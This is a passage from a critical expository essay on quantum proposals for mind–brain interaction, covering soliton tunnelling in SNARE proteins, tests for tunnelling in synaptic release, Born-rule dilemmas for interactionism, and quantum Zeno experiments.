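*The quantum physics of synaptic communication via the SNARE protein complex* (Glazebrook and Georgiev, 2018) is the most developed attempt to update the model. It replaces the unidentified quasiparticle with a Davydov soliton, a travelling packet of vibrational energy. In this version, the soliton twists the SNARE helices and makes the bundle zip up, which triggers exocytosis.

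A protein helix contains repeating units called peptide groups, and hydrogen bonds connect these groups in three parallel chains, or spines. Each group has a carbon–oxygen bond that can vibrate, and one quantum of this vibration, known as amide I, has an energy of 0.2 eV. The vibration slightly distorts the hydrogen bonds around it. The distortion lowers the vibration's energy at that place and so helps to keep it from spreading out. For a single spine with equal coupling in both directions, the equations are

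iħ da_n/dt = −J(a_{n+1} + a_{n−1}) + χ(b_{n+1} − b_{n−1})a_n

M d²b_n/dt² = w(b_{n−1} − 2b_n + b_{n+1}) − Qχ(|a_{n−1}|² − |a_{n+1}|²)

Here a_n is the amplitude for finding the vibration at group n, b_n is that group's average displacement, M is its mass and Q is the number of quanta. J measures how readily the vibration passes to the next group, w is the stiffness of the hydrogen bonds and χ is the strength of the coupling between vibration and displacement. The vibration disperses if χ is zero and stays where it began if χ is too large.

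Georgiev adds that, at the synapse, synaptotagmin clamps the SNARE complex and this clamp forms the barrier. Calcium loosens the clamp, which makes the soliton more likely to tunnel through. Glazebrook and Georgiev calculate the probability of exocytosis from the soliton's mass and the barrier's properties. As in the 1992 model, agreement with the measured probability would only weakly support the proposal unless separate experiments had determined the mass and the barrier's properties.

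The soliton's mass is a problem for this proposal. In this model, a vibration spread over many groups has an effective mass of ħ²/(2Jr²), where r is the distance between groups. With the values that the two researchers use in later work, J = 0.00097 eV and r = 0.45 nm, this is about 195 electron masses, and the soliton is heavier still because it carries the distortion with it. Beck and Eccles's 1992 model set a limit of about 10 electron masses for a particle confined within several nanometres, so the proposed trigger fails the test they set for their own. Heat rarely creates an amide I quantum, since the quantum's energy of 0.2 eV is about 7.5 k_BT, but it can disrupt the motion of an existing one.

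Georgiev and Glazebrook (2019), in *Quantum tunneling of Davydov solitons through massive barriers*, simulated the clamp by making three neighbouring peptide groups in a spine much heavier than the rest. A soliton that started out spread over five groups bounced once before it passed a barrier with 300 times the normal mass per group, and twice before it passed one with 600 times. Even at 200 times the normal mass, passing the barrier took 16 to 24.5 picoseconds (ps, millionths of a microsecond), depending on the symmetry of the coupling. It is questionable whether a clamp behaves like this, because the heavier barriers represent an attached protein as rigidly fixed to the helix, and a flexible attachment would let a peptide group vibrate without moving the whole protein.

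The 2019 simulations also left out thermal noise. Georgiev and Glazebrook (2022), in *Thermal stability of solitons in protein α-helices*, added it as friction and random forces at 310 kelvin. In a single spine, a soliton with one quantum lasted about 4 ps, less than it had needed to pass the barrier. A soliton with more quanta lasted up to about 20 ps but didn't move.

Simulations of the complete helix gave better results. Its three spines are joined sideways by strong chemical bonds. In one simulation, a soliton with three quanta dispersed within 2 ps without these bonds and lasted about 30 ps with them. In twenty runs of a simplified model of the whole helix, the soliton lasted 33.2 ± 8.8 ps on average and moved at 394 metres per second, so it travelled about 13 nm, roughly the length of a SNARE bundle. Georgiev and Glazebrook argue that earlier simulations by Lomdahl and Kerr gave very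 short lifetimes because they left out the sideways bonds. This is a fair reply to an old objection to Davydov's theory, but the model of release needs a soliton that tunnels through the clamp at body temperature with the measured probability, and the thermal simulations contain no clamp. *Quantum tunneling of three-spine solitons through excentric barriers* (2022) does add barriers to the three-spine helix, and reports that a barrier on only one spine can reflect or trap the soliton.

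The experimental support is indirect. Georgiev and Glazebrook cite a measurement in the muscle protein myoglobin, where amide I vibrations lasted at least 15 ps. This shows that the energy can persist in a protein for a useful time, but not that it forms a soliton, travels along SNARE helices or makes them zip. It is also unclear from the equations how much of the behaviour is quantum. Cruzeiro points out that they have much in common with the equations of a mixed model that treats the vibration as quantum and the rest of the protein as classical.

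Georgiev and Glazebrook suggest that three quanta come from the breakdown of one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, which releases about 0.63 eV. The timing is harder to explain, because calcium stays near the vesicle for 300 microseconds, about nine million times as long as the soliton lasts. ATP would therefore have to break down at the SNARE complex soon after calcium loosens the clamp, or do so repeatedly while the clamp is loose. The best-known role of ATP at SNARE complexes comes after fusion, when the enzyme NSF uses it to pull them apart for reuse.

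### How to test for tunnelling

The simplest test is to vary the temperature, since warming should speed up thermal crossing of a barrier but hardly affect tunnelling through a fixed one. Electron transfer depends partly on thermal motion, so its sensitivity to temperature falls between the two.

*Synaptotagmin-1 enables frequency coding by suppressing asynchronous release* reports the rate of spontaneous release, in which single vesicles fuse without a nerve impulse, at two temperatures. The receiving cells registered an average of 9.7 such events per second at 22 °C and 22.3 at 32 °C. If this increase reflects a single barrier, its activation energy is about 0.65 eV. The table compares the result with the predictions for the same change in temperature.

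| Process | Activation energy (eV) | Factor by which the rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnelling through a fixed barrier | about 0 | about 1 |
| Electron transfer with λ = 0.8 eV and ΔG = 0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Thermal crossing of a 25–30 k_BT barrier | 0.67–0.80 | 2.4–2.8 |
| Measured spontaneous release | 0.65 | 2.3 |

The measured rise in release rate with warming is close to the prediction for thermal crossing. The match may be partly coincidental, since rates varied widely between cells and warming also changes the supply of vesicles. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with a trigger whose rate depends only on tunnelling through a fixed barrier.

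Electron transfer passes this test only under less favorable assumptions. If λ is kept at 0.8 eV, an activation energy of 0.65 eV requires the final state to lie about 0.64 eV above the initial one. The electron would then tend to jump back unless the next step followed very quickly. Alternatively, the electron transfer might depend only weakly on temperature, and other steps might account for most of the rise.

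The responses to nerve impulses are less clear. In the same experiments, the response to a single impulse had the same peak size at both temperatures, and the total charge that flowed was greater at 22 °C. This could be cited as evidence for tunnelling, but it could also result from opposite effects of temperature cancelling out. For instance, cooling prolongs the nerve impulse, which can let in more calcium. At synapses between the eye and the thalamus, *Temperature effects on synaptic transmission and neuronal function in the visual thalamus* found that warming raised the release probability. The supply of replacement vesicles also rose, by about 70%, while the size of the available pool stayed the same.

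Fat cells release hormones by exocytosis, and how strongly temperature affects the rate depends on which step limits it. *Cooling Reduces cAMP-Stimulated Exocytosis and Adiponectin Secretion at a Ca2+-Dependent Step* gives an activation energy of 5.7 kJ/mol (0.06 eV) without calcium and 53 kJ/mol (0.55 eV) with it. The second figure is uncertain, because the same paper reports that the rate rises 3.3-fold for every ten degrees, which would imply about 90 kJ/mol. The weak temperature dependence without calcium isn't evidence of tunnelling, since a low thermal barrier would produce it too.

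Isotope substitution could help test whether the particle whose tunnelling is proposed to trigger release is a proton or an electron. Deuterium is chemically almost the same as hydrogen but has twice the mass. If a proton tunnels through a given barrier once in 100 attempts, a deuteron does so only about once in 670. A large drop in release after replacing hydrogen with deuterium would therefore point to proton tunnelling, if other effects could be ruled out. Bathing a neuron in heavy water wouldn't be enough to show this, because heavy water also changes hydrogen bonds and viscosity. If the particle were an electron, the substitution would affect its transfer only indirectly, because the electron's mass would stay the same.

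Testing the soliton model would require a different substitution. Replacing ordinary carbon with carbon-13 in one carbon–oxygen bond would lower the bond's vibrational energy by about 2%, or 4 meV. That is more than four times J, so a single substitution might trap or scatter the soliton, but it should barely affect the ordinary mechanics of zipping. Purified SNARE proteins in artificial membranes would be the natural system for this test.

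Recordings from a single release site could show how many steps precede fusion. If one random step controls release, at a constant rate while calcium is present, the waiting times should follow an exponential curve. Several steps in sequence would produce a delay and then a peak. *Nanodomain coupling explains Ca2+ independence of transmitter release time course* found that raising external calcium from 0.7 to 4 millimolar increased the peak release rate 34-fold but left the half-duration of release at just under half a millisecond. It proposes that the calcium channels lie very close to the sensors, so a brief local pulse of calcium controls the timing. An exponential curve alone wouldn't be evidence of tunnelling, because a single thermal crossing produces the same shape. The experimenter would have to repeat the recordings at several temperatures, with the calcium pulse held constant, and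 see whether the rate of the last step changed.

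## Can a mind change the odds of a quantum event?

Even if physiologists found an electron whose tunnelling triggers transmitter release, Beck and Eccles's proposal would still require an intention to raise the probability of release. Quantum theory already gives that probability. The mind must either leave that probability unchanged or alter it, and each option raises a problem for the proposal.

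### The dilemma

The argument runs as follows.

1. Together with the Born rule, the physical state of the nerve terminals just before an impulse arrives fixes the probability of every pattern of release.
2. When a person intends to act, the patterns occur either with those probabilities or with different ones.
3. If the probabilities are the same, the intention makes no difference to how often any pattern occurs, and so none to how often the arm goes up as a result.
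4. If the probabilities are different, the Born rule fails in the brain.
5. So an intention changes how often the arm goes up only if the Born rule fails in the brain.

Mohrhoff supports the third step by imagining many identical brains and comparing the same vesicle in each. If there are 10,000 brains and the release probability is 25%, about 2,500 of these vesicles will release their transmitter, give or take 43. Now suppose every brain's owner intends to bend a finger, and nothing else is different. All the fingers should bend, so the intention must show up somewhere in the statistics. Mohrhoff argues that if the percentage is unchanged for every vesicle in the brain, the intention had no effect, and if it rises to 30% for some of them, the physical state didn't fix the odds after all. Nobody can prepare identical brains, so this is only a thought experiment, used to clarify what "making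 a difference" would mean.

Beck and Eccles could avoid the fourth step by claiming that the intention changes the physical state before the Born rule applies, for instance by lowering the barrier. The Born rule would then hold for the lowered barrier. Mohrhoff thinks any influence on their quasiparticle would have to work this way. But the barrier is electrical, and Maxwell's equations determine the electromagnetic field from the charges that produce it. If the field changed while the charges stayed the same, Maxwell's equations would fail instead. The conclusion should therefore be that either the Born rule or some other physical law fails.

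### Choosing outcomes without changing the frequencies

An interactionist might reply that the Born rule governs only long runs of events. A mind could then choose each outcome freely, as long as its choices matched the rule's frequencies overall.

Burns (1999) argues in *Volition and Physical Laws* that this restricts the will unreasonably. Suppose there is a 1% chance that you will stand up and recite a nursery rhyme when the idea occurs to you. If your behaviour is random, the chance that you will recite it on three occasions in a row is one in a million, but if you have free will, you can do it whenever you like. To keep to the average afterwards, you might have to refrain for the next million days, or other people might have to refrain because you had used up the quota. The example is a little unfair, because someone who has decided to prove a point about free will is in a different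 brain state from someone idly considering a nursery rhyme. The physical odds may be much higher in that state, but then the brain state explains the recitals.

The frequencies also have to be right within each group of similar events. A synapse might release transmitter on 30% of impulses when its owner intends to act and on 20% of an equal number of other impulses. The overall rate would be the expected 25%, but anyone who sorted the impulses by the owner's reported intentions would find the difference. If the physical state was the same in both groups, the Born rule has failed in each.

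To escape this, the mind's choices would have to look like independent random events with a probability of 25%, however anyone sorted them. It is consistent to hold that the mind settles every outcome in this way, and no experiment could show otherwise. But a person's intentions would then succeed exactly as often as physics predicts, no matter how much he wanted them to succeed.

### Two synapses

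The mind could also coordinate the synapses without changing the odds at any one of them. Mohrhoff's comparison of single vesicles does not cover this possibility.

Suppose two synapses each release transmitter with a probability of 0.25. If they are independent, the probability that both release on the same impulse is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If a mind coordinates them perfectly, either both release or both fail to, and the probability that both release is 0.25.

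| Outcome | Independent | Perfectly coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Only synapse A releases | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Only synapse B releases | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Neither releases | 0.5625 | 0.75 |

A physiologist who recorded from either synapse alone would find release on 25% of impulses, with or without coordination. But if the receiving cell fires only when it gets both signals at once, coordination makes it fire four times as often. Coordination could also make some effects certain. If an act required exactly one of four synapses to release, a mind could make them release in turn, so that each still released a quarter of the time and the act never failed. With independent release, exactly one of the four would release only 42% of the time.

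The Born rule covers pairs of events as well as single ones, however. Each synapse has an amplitude of 0.5 for release and 0.866 for no release. If the two are independent, the amplitude for joint release is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its square is 0.0625. To get a joint probability of 0.25 from the Born rule, the physical state would have to be a different one:

ψ = 0.5|both release⟩ + 0.866|neither releases⟩

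Physicists call a state like this entangled because it can't be split into a separate state for each synapse. If the synapses begin in the independent state but behave as though they were in the entangled one, the correlations between the two violate the Born rule, even though each synapse on its own obeys it.

If the physical state already contains the correlation, it breaks no law, but the mind isn't needed to explain it. Variation in the strength of nerve impulses can also produce a correlation, without entanglement. Suppose that half of all impulses are strong and make each of two synapses release independently with a probability of 0.5, while the other half are weak and have no effect. Each synapse then releases 25% of the time, and both release together 12.5% of the time, which is twice the rate expected if their releases were unrelated. So a physiologist who found correlated release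 would first look for a shared physical cause.

### 100,000 synapses

To move an arm, an intention would have to affect many more synapses than two. If 100,000 synapses release independently with a probability of 0.25, they average 25,000 releases per impulse. The standard deviation, which measures the typical variation around the average, is √(100,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 137. If the releases were perfectly coordinated, all 100,000 synapses would release on a quarter of the impulses and none on the rest. The average would still be 25,000, but the standard deviation would be about 43,300.

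Much weaker coordination would also have a large effect. For N synapses with release probability p, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for independent synapses to 1 for perfectly coordinated ones. A correlation of only 0.001 raises the standard deviation of the total from 137 to about 1,380. In a single pair of synapses, the same correlation raises the rate of joint release from 6.25% to 6.27%. A physiologist would need nearly seven million impulses for that difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously.

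A mind that shifted the odds directly could also produce a large total effect from small changes. Raising each release probability from 25% to 25.7% would add 700 releases on average, about five standard deviations. An experimenter who already knew that a single synapse's normal rate was 25% would need about 15,000 impulses for the shift to reach two standard errors. An interactionist can therefore fairly say that ordinary recordings from single synapses might have missed the effect, although a shift of any size would still break the rule.

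The shifts also have to favour the right pattern. *The Eccles-Beck Approach* points out that N synapses, each of which may or may not release transmitter, have 2ᴺ possible release patterns. For 100,000 synapses, that number has about 30,000 digits. A person who decides to raise an arm knows nothing about these patterns, so some process must connect the decision to the few that would raise it. In ordinary physiology, physical connections between neurons do this, but Beck and Eccles's proposal requires the mind to do at least part of it.

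The physicist Klaus Hepp raised a related objection in 1999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that uncorrelated random events at single synapses would most plausibly produce a random network of neurons, whereas mental activity corresponds to coherent activity in large groups of them. A group of random synapses can still be reliable, since a standard deviation of 137 is only about half a percent of 25,000. But the total is reliable because the individual quantum events average out, so a mind could affect it only by changing the odds or adding correlations.

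In his 2001 reply, Beck appealed to stochastic resonance, in which noise helps a detector respond to a weak signal. A detector that fires when its input exceeds 1 never responds to a signal that alternates between 0 and 0.8. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added, the detector fires about 34% of the time when the signal is at 0.8 and 2% of the time when it is at 0, so its firing now follows the signal. With too much noise, the firing depends much less on the signal. At a standard deviation of 5, the figures are 48% and 42%.

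Either quantum randomness or heat could provide the noise. In both cases, the order comes from the signal, and the noise only helps the detector register it. If the signal is physical, stochastic resonance may help explain how ordered activity arises from random synapses, but the mind plays no part in that explanation. If the signal comes from the mind, Beck still has to explain how the mind affects the detector's input.

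### Hiding within the uncertainty principle

Some interactionists have looked for room in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle instead. Burns (2012), in *The Action of Consciousness and the Uncertainty Principle*, describes the idea. If quantum theory doesn't allow an object's energy to be perfectly definite over a short time, perhaps a mind can change the energy by less than the uncertainty without breaking any law. Physicists often write the relation between energy and time as

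ΔE Δt ≥ ħ/2

In the proposal, ħ/(2Δt) is the most energy a mind can add or remove during a time Δt. Burns reports that Eccles used this idea in 1970, when he suggested that the mind moves vesicles.

For one millisecond, about the length of a nerve impulse, the limit is 5 × 10⁻³² joules. Thermal energy at body temperature is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, some 80 billion times as much. The limit equals the thermal energy only for times of about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, which is too short for anything as large as a vesicle to move a useful distance.

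David Wilson examined this proposal in detail in 1999. According to Burns, he considered several ways a mind might start a nerve impulse and found that none stayed within the limit. Moving a vesicle takes too much energy for too long, and a mind could not hold open the gate of a sodium channel, a small piece of protein, long enough to let the ions through. Clarke (2014), in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul*, used Beck and Eccles's model as his example and concluded that Heisenberg uncertainty is too small to affect how a synapse works.

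These are strong objections to the idea that a mind pushes on cell structures, but the energy limit is not part of quantum theory. The uncertainty relation sets a minimum of ħ/2 for the product of the two uncertainties, and the proposal treats this minimum as a maximum.

Physicists have also disputed the meaning of Δt. A particle's position can be measured and may be spread over a range of values, but time in standard quantum mechanics is the reading on a clock outside the system, so it is unclear what an "uncertainty in time" would be. In 1945, Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm gave the relation a precise meaning by taking ΔE as the spread of energies in the system's state and Δt as the time that some measurable quantity takes to change by about its own spread. A state with a very definite energy must therefore change slowly. In 1961, Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm argued that a quick measurement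 of energy need not be inaccurate, contrary to other physicists' interpretation of the relation. Nothing in the mathematics allows a system to "borrow" energy for a short time, as physicists sometimes informally say it can, or allows an outside agent to add energy unnoticed.

The limit of 5 × 10⁻³² joules therefore rules out hiding a larger energy change within quantum uncertainty, but it doesn't rule out a mind that influences electron tunnelling, which can happen without any change in total energy. The better objection is that this uncertainty is a statistical prediction, set by the quantum state, of how the results of many measurements will spread around their average. If a mind shifted every result by a tenth of the standard deviation, each one would look normal, but after 1,600 measurements the average would be off by four standard errors.

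Burns accepts Wilson's objection for large structures and proposes that the mind acts on water molecules. Each molecule undergoes tiny quantum fluctuations, which collisions magnify until they can completely change the molecule's direction. The mind would only have to control the direction of the fluctuations. Burns estimates that about 80 water molecules moving together could break one chemical bond in the gate of a sodium channel. With five bonds in each gate and five gates needed for a nerve impulse, 2,000 molecules would be enough.

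Each fluctuation in this model stays within the limits of the uncertainty principle, but the principle doesn't explain why the fluctuations would be coordinated. Even if each molecule had a 50% chance of moving the right way, 2,000 independent molecules would all do so only about once in 10⁶⁰² attempts. Burns acknowledges that ordering random motion in this way contradicts the second law of thermodynamics, and suggests extending the law to cover the action of consciousness. The model is also meant to explain psychokinesis, the alleged power of the mind to move outside objects, which Burns regards as established but most scientists do not.

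### Accepting a new law

Mohrhoff agrees that a mind that affects the brain would violate physical laws, but he doesn't think this counts against interactionism. In his view, the laws describe how matter behaves when nothing nonphysical acts on it. Physicists derive Maxwell's equations on the assumption that only particles affect the motion of particles, and that this influence follows mathematical laws. To use the equations as proof that a mind can't affect a charged particle is to assume the point at issue. (He makes a similar reply to the separate objection from energy conservation.)

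Mohrhoff is right that the laws don't logically exclude exceptions in brains. The case against exceptions has to be inductive, like Papineau's case for closure, and it is weaker for the fine details of a living brain than for a physics laboratory. Mohrhoff adds that the exceptions must be tiny, since a mind that could exert large forces wouldn't need such a complicated body. This makes his view compatible with the lack of evidence for exceptions, but it isn't a reason to believe they occur.

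He also holds that mathematics can't describe the mind's action. If it could, he argues, the mind would be just another kind of matter under another kind of law. This seems too strict. A law might specify that a certain type of intention raises the release probability at certain synapses from 25% to 25.7%, without specifying what a mind is made of or where it is. An interactionist who accepted such a law could test it.

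Stapp came to accept a change to the Born rule as well, although his earlier theory was supposed to leave it intact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed a "semi-orthodox" approach in 2015, in which the outcomes of quantum events are not really random, because the values in observers' minds make positively valued outcomes more likely. He had already suggested a slight bias towards positive emotional states in a paper that his list, *Some of My Recent Papers and Communications in Various Versions*, dates to January 2012.

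In *Seeming Backward-in-Time Actions*, Stapp (2017) calls the theory "quasi-orthodox" and explains how it would allow a person to act. The person asks a question to which "yes" would be a welcome answer, and nature tends to give that answer. An intention to raise an arm could then succeed more often than the Born rule predicts, even without the quantum Zeno effect.

As evidence, Stapp cited the psychologist Daryl Bem's report that people can anticipate random events. As Stapp describes the experiment, a person chooses one of two screens, and only then do random number generators decide which screen will show a picture and whether the picture will be erotic. By chance, half of the erotic pictures should appear on the chosen screen, but Bem reported 53%. Stapp suggests that once the person had chosen, nature favoured the outcome they would enjoy, and that they foresaw nothing. Bem's figure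 would require the probability of an erotic picture appearing on the chosen screen to rise from 25% to about 27%.

The evidence is poor. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues repeated Bem's experiment with more than 2,000 people in the Transparent Psi Project, published in 2023, and found that participants chose the erotic picture's location just under 50% of the time. Stapp proposed testing his explanation by having other observers see the random number before the picture appears, which he expected would make Bem's effect vanish. But without a reliable effect to begin with, we could learn nothing from its absence. A bias towards what observers want should also show up in other experiments, since physicists often hope for a particular result.

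*The Eccles-Beck Approach* raised a further objection to Beck and Eccles, in defence of Stapp's earlier theory. If a mind could change the odds of a collapse, it could in principle send messages backward in time. Suppose many pairs of entangled particles are split between two distant places, and detectors always find both members of a pair on the same side of their boxes, with even odds of left and right. If someone here could make "left" come up 60% of the time by wanting it, the distant particles would also turn up on the left 60% of the time, and a person there could read the message at once. Burns (1999) explains that, under special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two such distant events came first. For some of them, the message would arrive before it was sent.

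Stapp's later proposal faces the same difficulty, unless an additional rule prevents the bias from affecting entangled particles. Mohrhoff's version avoids it, because a mind that changed the forces on a particle would alter what happens to that particle but not the statistics of its distant partner.

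## The quantum Zeno effect in physics

Stapp's earlier theory uses the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement slows a system's change, to explain how the mind could influence the brain without altering the Born rule. The effect follows from the ordinary rules of quantum theory, and physicists have observed it in trapped ions and cold atoms.

### Why frequent measurement slows change

Suppose that the particle in the symmetrical box starts on the left and can tunnel through the barrier. Left alone, it moves gradually to the right and back again. After a time t, the probability of finding it on the right is

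P = sin²(Ωt/2)

where Ω is a constant that depends on the barrier. At the time T = π/Ω, the particle is certain to be on the right.

The sine of a small angle is nearly equal to the angle, so P starts out as (Ωt/2)². The amplitude for being on the right grows in proportion to the time, and the Born rule squares it. Halving the time therefore cuts the chance of leaving to a quarter. Now suppose that an experimenter checks the particle's position n times, at equal intervals, during the time T. The chance of finding it on the right at the first check is about (π/2n)². If the particle turns out to be on the left, the check puts it back in the state |L⟩, and the amplitude for being on the right has to build up from zero again. Over all n checks, the chance that the particle leaves is about

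n × (π/2n)² = π²/4n ≈ 2.5/n

With ten checks, the experimenter has a 78% chance of finding the particle on the left every time. With 100 checks the chance is 97.6%, and with 1,000 it is 99.75%.

The same argument works for other systems. If ΔE is the spread of energies in the starting state, the probability of finding the system in that state at all n checks is

S(T) ≈ [1 − (ΔE T/ħn)²]ⁿ ≈ 1 − (ΔE)²T²/(ħ²n)

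for large n, and this approaches 1 as n increases.

Greenfield, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Tutorial*, trace the idea to von Neumann's 1932 treatise. He imagined a series of measurements, each slightly different from the last, and showed that the system's state follows them. Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan gave a general proof in 1977 that frequent measurement holds a state in place, and named the result after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible. They presented it as a paradox because an unstable particle still decays in a bubble chamber, even though its visible track looks like continuous observation. Itano, in *Perspectives on the quantum Zeno paradox*, explains that the interactions that form the track are too infrequent to affect the particle's lifetime.

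### The trapped-ion experiment

*Quantum Zeno effect* (Itano, Heinzen and colleagues, 1990) reports the best-known demonstration, which followed a proposal by the physicist R. J. Cook. The experimenters trapped about 5,000 beryllium ions and used two energy levels of each ion, level 1 and level 2, in place of left and right. A radio signal lasting 256 milliseconds was just long enough to drive every ion from level 1 to level 2. While the signal was on, they applied between 1 and 64 laser pulses of 2.4 milliseconds each, at equal intervals. Ions in level 1 scattered about 72 photons per pulse, while ions in level 2 were unaffected and scattered none, so the scattered light was a record of each ion's level. After the radio signal ended, the experimenters turned the laser on again and estimated from the brightness how many ions were in level 1.

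The density matrix gives the expected result. Let D be the probability of level 1 minus the probability of level 2. D starts at 1, and by the first pulse it has fallen to cos(π/n). The pulse removes the off-diagonal terms but leaves the two probabilities unchanged. The next interval multiplies D by cos(π/n) again, and so on, until after n pulses D is cosⁿ(π/n). The probability of finding an ion in level 2 is then

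P₂ = ½[1 − cosⁿ(π/n)]

The last pulse comes at the end of the radio signal, so with n = 1 nothing interrupts the transition. The table compares this formula with the results. The corrected prediction allows for the pulses' length and for a small side effect of the laser, which slowly moves ions from level 2 to level 1.

| Pulses | Formula | Corrected prediction, level 1 to 2 | Observed, level 1 to 2 | Observed, level 2 to 1 |
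|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.335 | 0.363 |
| 8 | 0.235 | 0.201 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| 16 | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.103 | 0.106 |
| 32 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.013 | 0.061 |
| 64 | 0.037 | 0.006 | −0.006 | 0.075 |

The measurement error is about 0.02, so one result could be slightly below zero. With 64 pulses, the laser was on for 60% of the time, and the radio signal had little effect on the ions during the pulses. But if the signal had driven the ions for the remaining 40% of the time without any measurements, it would still have moved about 35% of them to level 2. The laser time affects the 16-pulse result less, because those pulses took up only 15% of the time. The observed transition probability was 0.103, compared with about 0.95 for an uninterrupted signal lasting the other 85% of the time.

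The last column comes from runs in which the ions started in level 2. An ion that stays there scatters no light, so the absence of scattered photons registers its level. The transition slowed in these runs too. The probability stopped falling at 64 pulses because the laser itself moved some ions to level 1 as a side effect.

*Quantum measurements and new concepts for experiments with trapped ions* points out that the formula gives the chance that an ion is in level 2 at the end, so it misses any ions that left level 1 and returned in the meantime. The chance that an ideal series of pulses would find an ion in level 2 at least once is 1 − cos²ⁿ(π/2n). For two pulses this is 0.75, compared with 0.5 from the formula. By 64 pulses the two figures are nearly equal, at 0.038 and 0.037, so the difference matters little where the effect is strongest. Balzer, in *The Quantum Zeno Effect*, reports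 that the ion's change still slowed down in a later experiment, which avoided the problem by using a single ion and recording the result of every measurement.

Critics also objected to the claim that each pulse had collapsed the ions' quantum states. Beige, Hegerfeldt and Sondermann, in *Atomic Quantum Zeno Effect for Ensembles and Single Systems*, report calculations that treat the laser as an ordinary physical influence on the ions, with no collapse. For 64 pulses, these give a transition probability of 0.008, while a calculation that assumes collapse and allows for the length of the pulses gives 0.006. The experiment could not distinguish between the two. Itano and his colleagues accepted that their result didn't depend on collapse, and that any interpretation of quantum mechanics that predicted the same numbers was acceptable. Itano (2019), in *The quantum Zeno paradox, 42 years on*,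 still describes disagreement about how to define the effect and whether it requires new physics.

### When measurement holds a state, and when it doesn't

The measurements must come while the chance of leaving is still growing with the square of the time. If a system instead has a constant chance k of decaying per unit of time, its probability of surviving for a time t is exp(−kt). With n checks, the probability of surviving for the whole time T is

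[exp(−kT/n)]ⁿ = exp(−kT)

If an atom decays exponentially and has an even chance of decaying in the next hour, that chance is the same whether someone checks it once or a million times. The quantum Zeno effect therefore depends on an early period of quadratic decay, as *Non-Hermitian Quantum Mechanics of Open Quantum Systems* (2026) also notes.

Quantum theory implies that real decays begin with a quadratic period, but it is usually far too short to use. When an atom emits a photon, this period lasts roughly the inverse of the photon's frequency, according to Itano and colleagues. For visible light that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, much shorter than their measurements. They instead drove a transition with a weak radio signal, which made the quadratic period last many milliseconds.

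The effect also depends on what is measured. In the box, the measurement must distinguish left from right. Suppose the experimenter instead measures whether the particle is in the equal superposition of left and right. Whatever the result, the particle is afterwards equally likely to be on either side, and repeating the measurement, however quickly, does not bring it back to the left. Greenfield and colleagues give the general mathematical condition that the measurement and the system's natural evolution must not commute, meaning that their order matters.

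Even with the right question, measuring too slowly can speed change up. Physicists call this the anti-Zeno effect. Suppose one side of the box is lower than the other, so that a particle left alone moves back and forth but never has more than a 10% chance of being on the right:

P = 0.1 sin²(Ωt/2)

After five full cycles, the undisturbed particle is certain to be back on the left. If an experimenter checks its position ten times, once every half cycle, each check has a 10% chance of finding that it has changed sides, and the probability that it ends up on the right is 45%. With 100 checks in the same total time, that probability falls to 19%, and with 1,000 to 2.4%. A few measurements therefore make the particle more likely to end up on the right, and only much more frequent measurement keeps it on the left.

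Both effects are hard to observe in unstable systems because the early period is so short. Itano describes a 2001 experiment in which Martin Fischer, Braulio Gutiérrez-Medina and Mark Raizen let atoms tunnel out of a trap made of light. They controlled the interactions well enough to observe slower decay under some conditions and faster decay under others.

The strength of the effect also depends on how long each measurement lasts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Zeno Effect in the Spatial Evolution of a Single Atom*, released a cold atom from a laser trap and let it move freely for a total of 45 microseconds, briefly flashing the trap back on at regular intervals to test whether the atom was still there. With flashes of 0.4 microseconds, the chance of losing the atom fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of flashes. Their fitted curve gives a loss of about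 21% for ten flashes and 6% for twenty. Flashes of 5 microseconds worked less well because the atom had time to move inside the trap while it was on.

The trap's light also exerts a force on the atom, so the flashes are not pure measurements. Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.4 microseconds is too short for the force to matter. They also found that weak flashes only partly slowed the atom, and that gradually moving the place where they measured could carry the atom along, much as von Neumann had imagined.

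Beige and colleagues regard a completely frozen state as an over-idealisation because no real measurement is instantaneous. In practice, frequent measurement should slow a change by an amount that depends on the system and the measuring device.

### Measurement without an observer

None of these experiments needed a conscious observer to make the repeated measurements. In the 1990 experiment, nobody checked the ions between pulses. Itano and colleagues write that it makes no difference whether a working detector is present, because the scattered light already carries the record. Their detector would have registered less than one photon per ion per pulse. They took one reading at the end of each run, whether it used one pulse or 64, so the number of conscious observations stayed the same while the transition probability fell from 0.995 to about zero.

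Someone who believes that consciousness causes collapse could reply that the ions and the scattered light remained in a joint superposition until a person read the result. The experiment can't refute this, since a calculation without any collapse during the pulses fits the results. But on this view, the slowing still comes from the physical interaction between the laser and the ions. Itano defines a measurement for this purpose as any interaction that interrupts the system's evolution in the right way. Greenfield and colleagues likewise include "passive" measurements, in which the environment becomes correlated with the system and nobody records the outcome.

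This makes the effect easier to find in nature, but it doesn't help Stapp much, because his theory needs attention to supply the measurements. De Barros (2014) objects in *On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind* that a Zeno effect requires a physical measuring arrangement that the mind does not provide.

### A possible Zeno effect in cryptochrome

In the most relevant proposal from biology, a chemical reaction acts as the measurement. *Magnetosensitivity of tightly bound radical pairs in cryptochrome* (Denton, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Communications*) reports computer simulations, not measurements, of a protein that may help migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field.

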